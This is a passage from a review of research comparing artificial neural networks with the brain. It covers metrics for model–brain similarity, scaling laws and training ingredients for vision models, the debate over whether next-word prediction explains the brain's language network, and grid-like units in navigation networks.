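*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the paper on the network CORnet-S, tested whether layers with more units got better brain scores. The number of units correlated at 0.46 with scores for V4 but not significantly with scores for IT. A layer with many units can still vary in only a few directions, so this test can rule out an effect of size but not of effective dimension.

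### Using other brains as the standard

A stricter map would leave less room for such differences, and the strictest would pair each unit with one neuron. Even two brains can't be completely paired this way, because the number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary by a factor of two between people. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing the map's flexibility on comparisons between animals. It defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that still maps responses between animals as accurately as possible. A model must then match an animal under a map from this class.

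To work out what that class might look like, the team first studied a population of artificial "animals", copies of a network modelled on mouse vision with different random starts. Linear regression predicted one copy's activity from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The nonlinear rule at the end of each unit's calculation turned out to be responsible. Before that rule, the copies' activities were almost linearly related. The rule disturbed the relationship, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it, a pattern the team likens to a zip. Their improved map undoes the rule, applies a linear map *W* and applies the rule *φ* again:

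$$\hat{y} = \varphi\big(W\,\varphi^{-1}(x)\big)$$

This predicted the other copy better than plain regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses did not do substantially better, so a more flexible map would probably have captured little more.

A useful map should also distinguish one brain area from another. For this the team used a silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

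where *a* is the average dissimilarity between the same area in different animals and *b* the average dissimilarity to other areas. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.6, the score is 0.5. A map so rigid that it finds nearly everything different, with *a* at 0.90 and *b* at 0.95, scores only about 0.05. Something like this happened with soft matching, which pairs units almost one to one but allows for populations of different sizes. In the artificial population it was worse than regression both at predicting responses and at telling layers apart, because it often failed to recognise the same layer in two copies.

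Recordings from 31 mice gave a similar ranking, and an approximate version of the new map predicted responses better than plain regression did. The map had no such advantage in human fMRI data, perhaps because each voxel pools too many neurons for the nonlinear rule's effect to show. Ridge regression did best on those data, which supports using it in fMRI studies but doesn't support the usual practice of predicting in only one direction, from model to brain.

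If a model is to pass for another animal, prediction must work in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model. Thobani and colleagues used both to compare versions of Margalit's network, whose units have positions on a simulated cortical sheet. The versions scored almost the same when used to predict people's brain responses. Their scores differed strongly when the brain responses were used to predict the networks, and versions with a moderate pressure for neighbouring units to respond alike did better than versions without any. This reverse direction, which Chen and Bonner also used, penalises a network for features that the brain lacks. However, it also penalises features that the brain has but the recording missed, and Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that the limited sample of neurons may affect the result.

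Unit-by-unit comparisons are still useful alongside looser maps, because Khosla and colleagues found that brains and networks favour some of the same axes. Thobani and colleagues suggest that the best map may combine their treatment of the nonlinear rule with limits on how freely the map can mix units. Matching raw units may also underestimate the similarity if each unit helps represent several features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) separated such mixed features before comparing them, which improved the linear prediction of brain voxels by 13.9% for one network and by 3.5% for a vision transformer, a network that relates all patches of an image to one another.

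In 2025, Jenelle Feather, Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Aran Nayebi turned the comparison between brains into a pass mark. Alan Turing's test asks whether a machine's behaviour can pass for a person's. Their "NeuroAI Turing test" additionally requires that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. For a similarity score *s*, a model *M* and brains *B<sub>i</sub>*, one way to write the condition is

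$$\operatorname{mean}_{i}\, s(M,B_i) \;\ge\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\, s(B_i,B_j)$$

Comparing a model with how well one animal's responses predict another's differs from comparing it with the noise ceiling, which reflects the unreliability of the recordings. Suppose one monkey's IT responses predict 60% of the explainable variance in another's. A model that also predicts 60% would pass because no real monkey does better, even though 40% remains unexplained.

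The test's strictness depends on the score it uses, and incomplete recordings can make it too easy to pass. Researchers can record every unit in a model but may record only a few hundred neurons in an animal. The model can then predict a second animal's neural activity better than the first animal does simply because researchers have more complete data from the model.

A map limited to rotations leaves less freedom to exploit that advantage. With maps of roughly this kind, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues matched people's responses to one another far more accurately than they matched any of their four networks to people.

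## Which ingredients make a vision model resemble the visual system

The "evolution in silico" argument can identify a cause only if networks trained with different ingredients match the visual system to different degrees. Under the convergence view, capable networks should match it to similar degrees.

In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues looked for such differences among 224 existing vision models. They compared groups of models that differed in one respect and were otherwise as similar as possible. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted people's brain responses almost equally well, and so did networks trained on images alone and networks trained to match images with captions. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also cites earlier research that found a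 model's training data matters more than its objective. Mahner and colleagues found that no single factor accounts for universal dimensions, which is broadly consistent with these results.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, point out that existing models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say how much size and data each contribute to their resemblance to the visual system. The alternative is to train new models from scratch and change one thing at a time.

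### Eight versions of DINOv3

Raugel and colleagues did this with DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images. Five versions, ranging from 21 million to 7 billion parameters, were trained on 1.7 billion photographs from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. Three more versions, with 300 million parameters each, were trained on 10 million images of a single type: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

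The largest version's average encoding score rose from 0.03 to 0.09. It reached half its final score after about 800 million images, roughly 2% of its training. A person making three glances a second for 16 hours a day would need about 13 years to see that many images.

Model size mattered much less. In a separate comparison of the four smaller versions, the scores were 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, from smallest to largest. A fiftyfold increase in parameters raised the score by only 0.011. Scores improved mostly in higher-level areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, and little in V1 and V2.

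Training on everyday photographs, satellite images or pictures of cells improved a network's match with the brain, but the network trained on everyday photographs scored highest, in V1 as well as in prefrontal areas. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because brains have experience of everyday scenes and not of satellite images or cells. The network may also have scored highest because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday photographs, the same kind of image it had trained on. Scanning people while they look at satellite images would help to separate the two explanations.

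The team also tested whether the network's layers follow the same order as the brain's processing. Deeper layers tended to be the best predictors of areas farther from V1 (a correlation of 0.38) and of later MEG responses (0.96). Both correlations were negative before training, when the deepest layers best predicted the earliest responses. The network therefore has to learn the brain's order, because stacking layers is not enough to produce it.

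During training, the network also came to match brain areas in a consistent order. Scores for V1 and V2 reached half their final values early, and scores for prefrontal areas much later. This half-time had a correlation of 0.91 with an area's distance from V1. It also correlated with how much the area expands between infancy and adulthood (0.88), how thick it is (0.77) and how slowly it responds (0.71), and correlated negatively with its amount of myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85).

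This resembles the order in which a child's cortex matures, but the evidence is weaker than five strong correlations suggest. The analysis covered at most 15 areas, and all these properties tend to change together between the sensory and the prefrontal cortex. All the brain recordings came from adults. The study also can't show whether the objective matters, because all eight versions used the same objective.

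### Where the scores level off

Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 models from several architectural families. The training images came from ImageNet or from EcoSet, a collection chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people, and ranged from one picture per category to the whole set. The researchers compared the models with recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT in macaques, and with the mistakes that primates make when recognising objects. They described the results with curves of the form

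$$S = E - A\,X^{-\alpha}$$

where *S* is the score, *X* is a resource such as computing or data, and *E* is the level at which the score flattens out. The constants *A* and *α* determine how far below that level the curve starts and how quickly it rises. For the neural recordings, the fitted curve was

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

with *C* the amount of computing in units of 10<sup>13</sup> operations and 1 the highest score that the data allow. Each hundredfold increase in computing removes about half of the remaining distance to 0.48, so on this curve no amount of computing would take a model even halfway to a perfect score. The curve for behaviour, by contrast, rises towards 1, though slowly, with each hundredfold increase closing about a quarter of the gap. If both curves hold beyond the range tested, which Gokce and Schrimpf caution they may not, very large models would make the same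 mistakes as primates while still predicting their neurons only moderately well.

Architecture mattered mainly when data were scarce. Fully convolutional networks matched the brain fairly well before any training, and CORnet-S, which also has recurrent connections, did well after seeing few images. Transformers started with a weaker match and needed far more images to reach a similar level. Brain-match scores levelled off even in models trained without labels.

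Adding images helped more than adding parameters. According to the fitted curves, the best way to use ten times as much computing would be to train on about five times as many images with twice as many parameters. The type of image mattered too. The predicted limit was 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the curve for general image collections, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

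*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, by Gokce, Schrimpf and Yingtian Tang, extended the comparison to eight datasets, including macaque recordings, human fMRI and MEG, and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. The scores levelled off in all eight, but at different values. Twelve larger, ready-made models that the team had not used to fit the curves also followed them.

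Comparing networks only after they have levelled off may therefore hide the effect of architecture. Animals have limited experience to learn from, and some see well soon after birth. For the "evolution in silico" argument, it may be more informative to compare networks trained on limited data, where the differences between architectures are still large.

### Training on brain data

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf also tested whether training on brain recordings could take a network past the plateau. They fitted a linear map from the network to the recorded responses, froze the map, and then adjusted the network to reduce the prediction error. They alternated this with ordinary training on ImageNet to preserve the network's ability to recognise objects.

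After training on neural recordings, a small vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain is small but probably real. Training on one dataset usually improved scores on others, even across recording methods, and shuffling which recordings went with which pictures lowered the scores. The gains kept growing with more neural data, and recordings from later visual areas helped more than those from early ones. Two convolutional networks, however, benefited little or not at all.

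Improving the map had a larger effect than improving the network. Scores rose steadily as the team used more pictures to fit the map, and for four of six datasets the extrapolated curve reached 1. The extrapolation is long, but it suggests that part of the shortfall comes from having too few recordings to fit the map well. With the same network, a more elaborate map that shares most of its parameters across people raised the average from 0.516 to 0.527, using less than a tenth as many parameters as the linear map. That is nearly twice the gain the small transformer got from training on brain data.

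### Better recognition, worse match

In 2014, networks that recognized objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), for example, found that the newest recognition networks predicted IT responses better than older models did. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) that this relationship has reversed. On three sets of IT recordings hosted by Brain-Score, the networks with the highest ImageNet accuracy predicted neural responses less well than some less accurate ones.

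To find out why, the team used recordings from two monkeys that had seen each picture many times while looking at different points in it. Each neuron responds to only part of the visual field, so the recordings showed which parts of the picture drove it. The same trade-off appeared among 135 networks. A small convolutional network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses as well as a much larger one with 84.9% accuracy. Neither training without labels nor adversarial training made a difference. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background.

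Linsley and colleagues then added a constraint. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of about 200,000 pictures that identify the object. The "neural harmonizer" trains a network to rely on the same parts, by adding a term to the usual objective. Leaving out some details, the network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{recognition}} + \lambda\,\|G_{\text{network}} - G_{\text{human}}\|$$

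where each *G* is a map of how much every part of the picture matters to the decision. Six networks trained in this way predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the 135 others, without the usual trade-off.

The test was narrow, since each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the neurons came from regions that respond mainly to faces. One of the harmonized networks relied mostly on faces, heads and arms to predict the neurons' activity, while its ordinary counterpart relied more on backgrounds and edges. Anything that directs a network towards faces might therefore have raised the score. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50–60% of the variance.

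Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, place the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. In a larger collection of several hundred models, 111 recognised objects about as well as people. EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperformed people, predicted IT only as well as a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate models, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data helped to explain which ones matched IT best. Among the more accurate models, no design choice helped to explain this, whether architecture, size or training data. The convergence view predicts this loss of contrast between models, but these are all mediocre models of IT.

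Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf seem to contradict this. Among their models with at least 40% accuracy, brain scores still rose with accuracy, with correlations of 0.67 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.72 for those trained on EcoSet. But several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- A correlation that starts at 40% can be positive even if scores stop rising or fall above 70%.
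- The downward trends that Linsley and colleagues describe follow the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, and the best can get worse while the average improves.
- Most of the models that Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf used had trained on one of two collections with standard methods. Linsley and colleagues used ready-made models, whose designers had often added much more data and other ways of raising accuracy.
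- Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf averaged over many brain areas and recording methods, while Linsley and colleagues studied only IT.

The studies agree that greater accuracy now brings little or no improvement in the match with the brain. The evidence that the match declines is weaker, because it depends on which models and neurons researchers choose. Still, training on brain data reduced accuracy a little, which suggests that accuracy and similarity to the brain conflict slightly in the most accurate models.

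### Three explanations of the plateau

One explanation for the tied scores is that the models have converged. If so, they should remain tied under stricter measures and in controlled tests. Chen and Bonner provide the best support for this. They found that the part of each network that resembles the visual cortex is largely the part that other networks share. But convergence among networks doesn't explain why their scores stop well short of the maximum. Chen and Bonner measured how well brain responses predict a network's dimensions, not the reverse, so the brain could still contain a great deal that no network has.

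Models with similar overall scores also differ on more specific tests. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) tested networks for effects known from brains and perception. Many convolutional networks, but no vision transformers, followed Weber's law, which states that the smallest noticeable change in a quantity is proportional to that quantity. Plain transformers came close to the brain in prioritizing the overall shape of a display over its details, an effect that convolutional networks did not show. Models can also differ by type of brain recording. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared a few unusual models with similar overall scores and found that an adversarially trained image network did best on electrode recordings and EEG, while a model trained on pictures and language did best on fMRI and MEG.

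The measure could also be too weak to separate the models. If so, more sensitive measures should separate models that now tie, and a better map should raise scores without any change to the network. The gains from improving the map fit this prediction, as does Thobani and colleagues' finding that models tied when they were used to predict brain responses but differed when brain responses were used to predict them. Conwell and colleagues also suspected that flexible maps were hiding differences between their models.

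*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best vision models predicted people's brain responses at least as well as other people's brains did in almost every area. Linear encoding scores are therefore of little use for ranking these models further. This is compatible with the limit of 0.48 because that limit is relative to the noise ceiling of monkey recordings, not to how well one brain predicts another.

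*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) changed the weights of trained networks, including the one at the top of Brain-Score's neural ranking, step by step in directions that left their function the same. This moved a network's IT score up or down by as much as switching to another architecture would, but barely affected its scores for V1, V2 and V4. Two networks with the same architecture, objective and training data can therefore differ in brain score. A small gap between two individual models is poor evidence that an ingredient matters, although ordinary training may rarely arrive at such weights.

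However, a weak linear map can't be the whole explanation. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf found that RSA and CKA scores also levelled off, although they calculated these only for the layers they had chosen by encoding score.

The remaining explanation is that all these models lack a constraint that shaped the brain. If so, they should fall short in the same ways, and adding the constraint should raise their scores where more data and parameters do not. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, found that all 14 of their convolutional networks matched the brain similarly poorly in higher visual areas and for artificial objects, regardless of architecture, training or recurrent connections. Models of V1 show a similar limit. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that hand-designed filters still predict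 V1 much better than learned networks do. It also reports that ordinary training with labels only modestly improves the score of a network with random weights, while adversarial training improves it more.

Targeted changes to training can also make a network more similar to the brain region they are meant to match. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* built on the finding that a region at the front of the ventral visual cortex responds to objects shaped like animals as if they were animals. A network trained to share this bias correlated with the region at 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network trained to treat them as objects and 0.08 for an ordinary network. The bias gave no such advantage farther back in the ventral visual cortex.

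The harmonizer and training on brain recordings likewise show that networks can become more brain-like than their usual training makes them. But all three methods give the network part of the answer, in the form of human judgements or neural data, so they don't show what led brains to that answer, which the "evolution in silico" argument is meant to explain. Linsley, Feng and Serre recommend training on experience closer to an animal's own, but this may not be enough. Networks trained on video from infants' head cameras needed far less data than networks trained on ImageNet, but according to Linsley and colleagues they predicted neurons' responses only about as well.

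The most plausible explanation for the ties is that the measure is too weak to distinguish the models and that the models all lack some constraint. Improving the map between model and brain raises scores more than any change yet made to a large, well-trained network, but a poor map does not easily explain the models' shared failures on artificial objects and in V1. Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking models that tie, collecting enough recordings to fit the map well, and predicting both brain responses from the models and model responses from the brain. If the models' scores then differ, the old measure was too weak. If the models still tie, and score as well as one brain does at predicting another, they have probably converged on what brains share. If they tie below that level, they all lack the same thing.

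## Whether predicting the next word explains the brain's language system

Researchers have yet to identify the constraint that vision models lack, but some think the most important one for language is next-word prediction. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and their activity predicts brain responses to text and speech better than earlier models did. These researchers propose that the brain's language system resembles the models because evolution or learning has optimised it for prediction too. In the "evolution in silico" argument, next-word prediction would be the objective that produces the brain-like property.

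The brain's language system, or language network, is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. Researchers locate it in each person by finding the areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence that the network is specialised. It responds to language far more than to music or arithmetic, and people with brain damage confined to it lose language but can still do mathematics and work out what others are thinking.

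A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The usual measure of how well it does this is perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*th word of a text with *N* words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. For a single word, −log *P* is called its surprisal.

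### The case for prediction

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 models with three existing sets of brain recordings. Ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five read 52 sentences while electrodes recorded from their brains, and five listened to eight stories in a scanner. The best model, GPT2-XL, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories. The ceilings were low, however, at correlations of 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories.

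Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher encoding scores (a correlation of 0.44), but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the language system is optimised for prediction in order to extract meaning. Even models with random weights scored well above chance, which the team took as a sign that the architecture helps too.

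Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for predictions in the brain. They recorded brain activity with electrodes while people listened to a story, and fitted a regression from each word's embedding to the activity around that word. At 160 electrodes, the fit was best 150–200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. Before the word began, the fit was better for words that were easy to guess.

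Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King confirmed the link between next-word prediction and encoding scores in 2022 with much larger groups of 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG, as the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase points out in *Open reviews* (2025). In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Gramfort and King analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories and found that adding information about upcoming words to a language model's activity improved its fit to the recordings. They argued that the brain predicts over several timescales at once, whereas language models mainly predict nearby words.

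These studies support two claims that are easy to confuse. Schrimpf and colleagues claim that pressure to predict shaped the language system, while Goldstein and colleagues claim that the brain predicts upcoming words as someone listens. Either could be true without the other. For example, people might guess upcoming words to cope with noise even if the language system took its form from the need to convey meaning.

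### Features that are useful for many tasks

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) offer a rival explanation. To predict the next word, a model has to learn parts of speech, topics, what pronouns refer to and much else. These features are useful for almost any language task, so a brain that needs them for some other purpose would resemble the model anyway.

They tested this with fMRI recordings of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They took 97 representations from language models, grammatical taggers, translation networks and other systems, and confirmed that representations better at predicting the next word had higher encoding scores (a correlation of 0.85). But encoding scores correlated just as strongly (0.86) with how well a representation could predict the other 96, a measure of its general usefulness. They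 also correlated (0.78) with how well a representation could predict the activity of a network that translates English into German. None of the five listeners spoke fluent German, so this last correlation is unlikely to mean that their brains were optimised for translating into it.

Comparing the layers of a single model provides another test. A model's ability to predict the next word improves up to the last layer, but encoding scores peaked 60–80% of the way through the layers and then fell. In a 12-layer version of GPT-2, the last layer explained no more activity than the ninth did in any part of the cortex. If some area held predictions of the next word, one would expect the last layer to explain additional activity there.

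This counts against the claim about what the brain does while listening, at least at the resolution of fMRI. It is weaker evidence about origins, because training for prediction also shapes a model's middle layers, so a brain shaped by prediction could well resemble them. Antonello and Huth consider that version of the theory too vague to test. They also stress that their results count only against using encoding scores to support prediction, not against prediction itself.

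### Leaks and simple variables

A more basic problem affects the three datasets from 2021. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble one another, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Schrimpf and colleagues split the data at random, so they fitted the regression on some sentences of a passage and tested it on others. A model can then score well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar.

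To show how much this matters, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that does nothing else. Up to a constant, the *t*th feature of sentence *s* is

$$F_{st} = \begin{cases} e^{-(s-t)^2/2\sigma^2} & \text{if } s \text{ and } t \text{ are in the same passage} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *σ* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The model contains no information about words, yet on the shuffled data it outscored GPT2-XL in both experiments with passages. It also accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Its score drops to zero when whole passages are held back for testing. Shuffling even reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers: the early and late layers did best on shuffled data, and the middle layers did best when passages stayed together.

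With passages kept together, GPT2-XL explained just over 3% of the variance in the recordings. Feghhi and colleagues then calculated how much of this a set of simpler features *M* could account for:

$$\Omega(M) = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{M+\text{GPT2-XL}} - R^2_M}{R^2_{\text{GPT2-XL}}}\right)\times 100\%$$

Suppose that GPT2-XL explains 4% of the variance, the simple features 3.6%, and both together 4.4%. GPT2-XL then adds 0.8 points to the simple features, a fifth of what it explains alone, so they account for the other 80%. The actual results, adding one kind of feature at a time, were:

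| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus word meanings that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus the sense each word has in its sentence | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Only 10–19% of what GPT2-XL explained therefore required more than length, position and the meanings of individual words. Length and position accounted for at least 98% of what the version with random weights explained, which removes the evidence that the architecture alone is brain-like.

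In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to all three datasets and many more models. Once they stopped shuffling, the link between next-word prediction and encoding score was significant only if they included two models that ignore context, which do badly on both measures. Models trained to fill in a missing word from the text on both sides matched the brain as well as models trained to predict the next word, and so did recurrent networks. The earlier advantage of next-word models came partly from shuffling and partly from using the model's activity at the last word of each sentence, which disadvantages models that read in both directions.

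These controls may remove some real similarity along with the artefacts, because the meanings of individual words are part of language. In the recordings of single sentences, activity at many electrodes also rises from word to word as people build up the meaning, so a variable that counts word position can also track comprehension. But the analysis does establish that these three datasets cannot show which properties of language the models and the brain share.

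The problem does not extend to the whole field. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings and found only one that had shuffled its data. Nastase notes that the three datasets are small and mostly use short, artificial texts. He adds that the link with next-word prediction appears in longer and more natural recordings, including those of Antonello and Huth. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the match with the brain is specific to models trained on human language and persists after reducing the number of dimensions. So the correlation is probably real in better data, but researchers still disagree about what it means.

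### Brain activity before a word begins

A word's embedding can predict brain activity before the word begins, which had seemed to be more direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, reproduced this effect in MEG recordings, including its greater strength for predictable words, but showed how it could arise without such prediction. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", so the embedding of "Holmes" contains information about which word probably came before. A regression can use that information to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", even if the listener never anticipates "Holmes".

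To test this, they replaced the brain recordings with either a sequence of fixed word vectors, which don't depend on context, or the sound of the speech itself. Neither can predict anything, but in both cases a word's embedding still predicted what came before the word. It did so better for predictable words, except when the sound was used in one dataset.

Goldstein and colleagues had foreseen this concern and removed repeated word pairs, but when Schönmann and colleagues did the same, the effect remained in the sound. It also remained after they removed from each embedding everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word. The controls therefore don't isolate anticipation. The brain may still anticipate words, but this method can't establish whether it does. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls for experiments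 that test causes directly.

Other evidence that people anticipate words doesn't depend on comparing representations. According to the review *Linguistics and human brain*, surprisal reliably predicts brain responses, including the N400, a voltage change about 400 milliseconds after a word. People also read surprising words more slowly. But these effects occur after the word appears, so they might reflect difficulty fitting it into the sentence rather than a failed prediction.

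### How the match changes with training and size

If prediction is what makes models brain-like, their match to the brain should keep improving as they learn to predict better. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with eight Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the models at 34 stages of training with five sets of brain recordings, testing the match on stories or topics not used in the fit. They rejected CKA as a measure of the match because it gave random strings of text about the same score as real sentences.

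The models' match to the brain barely changed over the first 128 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training. It then rose steeply, peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and levelled off or declined over the rest of the 300 billion. The models' predictions kept improving throughout. Up to about 2 billion tokens, models that predicted better also matched the brain better, but after that the relationship weakened.

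A defender of the prediction hypothesis could reasonably reply that large models eventually predict the next word better than people can, so a brain that evolved to predict within human limits should resemble a model of roughly human skill. The models' fit to human reading times also stopped correlating with their match to the brain at this stage, which is compatible with that reply.

AlKhamissi and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the distinction between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with a plural subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning and general knowledge. The match with the brain rose with scores on grammar tests, and much less closely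 with scores on reasoning and common sense, which kept improving later. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the left hemisphere's advantage over the right also emerges along with formal competence. If learning grammar produces the match with the brain, any objective that teaches grammar might do as well as prediction.

Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a modern language model is trained on. In 2024, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. This would remove one objection to treating language models as models of human learning. But the study used only the recordings of people reading passages, with shuffled data, and its result is hard to reconcile with the Pythia models, which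 had hardly begun to improve after 100 million words. Part of the difference may come from repetition, since a model can be trained on a small collection many times.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also implies that larger models and models trained on more tasks should match the brain better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis. The individual results are more mixed. Several studies found that larger models matched the brain better, but when one team controlled for the number of dimensions in each model's activity, the advantage shrank or reversed. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict the match when they compared the same number of units from every model. Training on many kinds of instruction raised brain-match scores by 6% on average in a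 study of 25 models, but another study found no significant benefit among models of equal size. The largest Pythia model is small by current standards, so these results can't rule out a different trend in the biggest models.

### Prediction as one possible route

Interventions would provide stronger evidence about causes. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to lose their match with brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept the match. This suggests that the features models share with the brain are useful for language. It also suggests that a model can remain good at predicting words without being very brain-like, which is some evidence against the view that the word-prediction objective explains the resemblance.

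*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes another kind of intervention, in which researchers used a language model to pick sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the language network. The sentences had the intended effect on new participants who read them. The network's response depended most on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. So language models are good enough to control the network's activity, and the network is sensitive to how predictable its input is, but neither result shows which objective shaped the network.

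Two further studies suggest that predicting words and predicting brain activity draw on partly different information. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) traced which earlier words contribute to each kind of prediction and found that the two tasks have complementary requirements. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models matched brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, but surprisal could not explain why some layers matched better than others.

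The "evolution in silico" argument requires that otherwise similar networks trained for other purposes lack the brain-like property. The evidence for this requirement is the weakest part of the case. Models that fill in missing words match the brain about as well as those that predict the next word, so looking ahead does not seem to be essential. But filling in a gap is still a form of prediction, so the broader idea that a brain-like system comes from learning to infer words from their context could still be right.

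Nobody in this debate has yet reported the decisive comparison, which would train networks with the same architecture on the same text but for different tasks. Some would predict words, while others might match sentences to translations or to pictures of what they describe. The test would need hours of natural speech per listener, and controls for position, speaking rate and individual word meanings. If the predictive networks had a clear advantage, prediction would be a serious candidate for what shaped the language system. The current evidence supports only the weaker claim that learning to predict words is one way to acquire features that the brain also uses.

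## When an emergent property counts as an explanation: the case of grid cells

Researchers have trained thousands of networks on one navigation task, varying almost everything else, to find out why some of them develop units that resemble grid cells. No one has yet run comparable experiments for language.

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists reported these cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus has place cells, which fire at one or a few places. Grid cells form a handful of modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

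Most researchers think that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as people do when they cross a dark room. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why modules suit this task. If one cell in a module is active and the animal moves 10 centimetres north, the next cell to fire is always the one whose lattice lies 10 centimetres farther north, wherever the animal started. Place cells with a single field follow the same rule, but they need at least one cell for every position. Modules need fewer cells because each position has its own combination of active cells. Thirty place cells can mark 30 positions, while three modules of ten cells each can in principle mark up to 1,000.

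This explains how a brain could use grid cells, but it doesn't establish whether any system that learns path integration would develop them. Early network studies suggested that such systems would.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. After training, some units were active when the animal was at the points of a regular lattice, and others when it was near walls or within parallel bands. The wall units appeared before the grid-like ones, the same order as in young rats.

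The grid-like units only partly matched real grid cells. Their lattices were square in square rooms and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rat grid cells have triangular lattices even in square rooms. The units appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the network and penalised high activity, so training on path integration alone was not enough to produce them.

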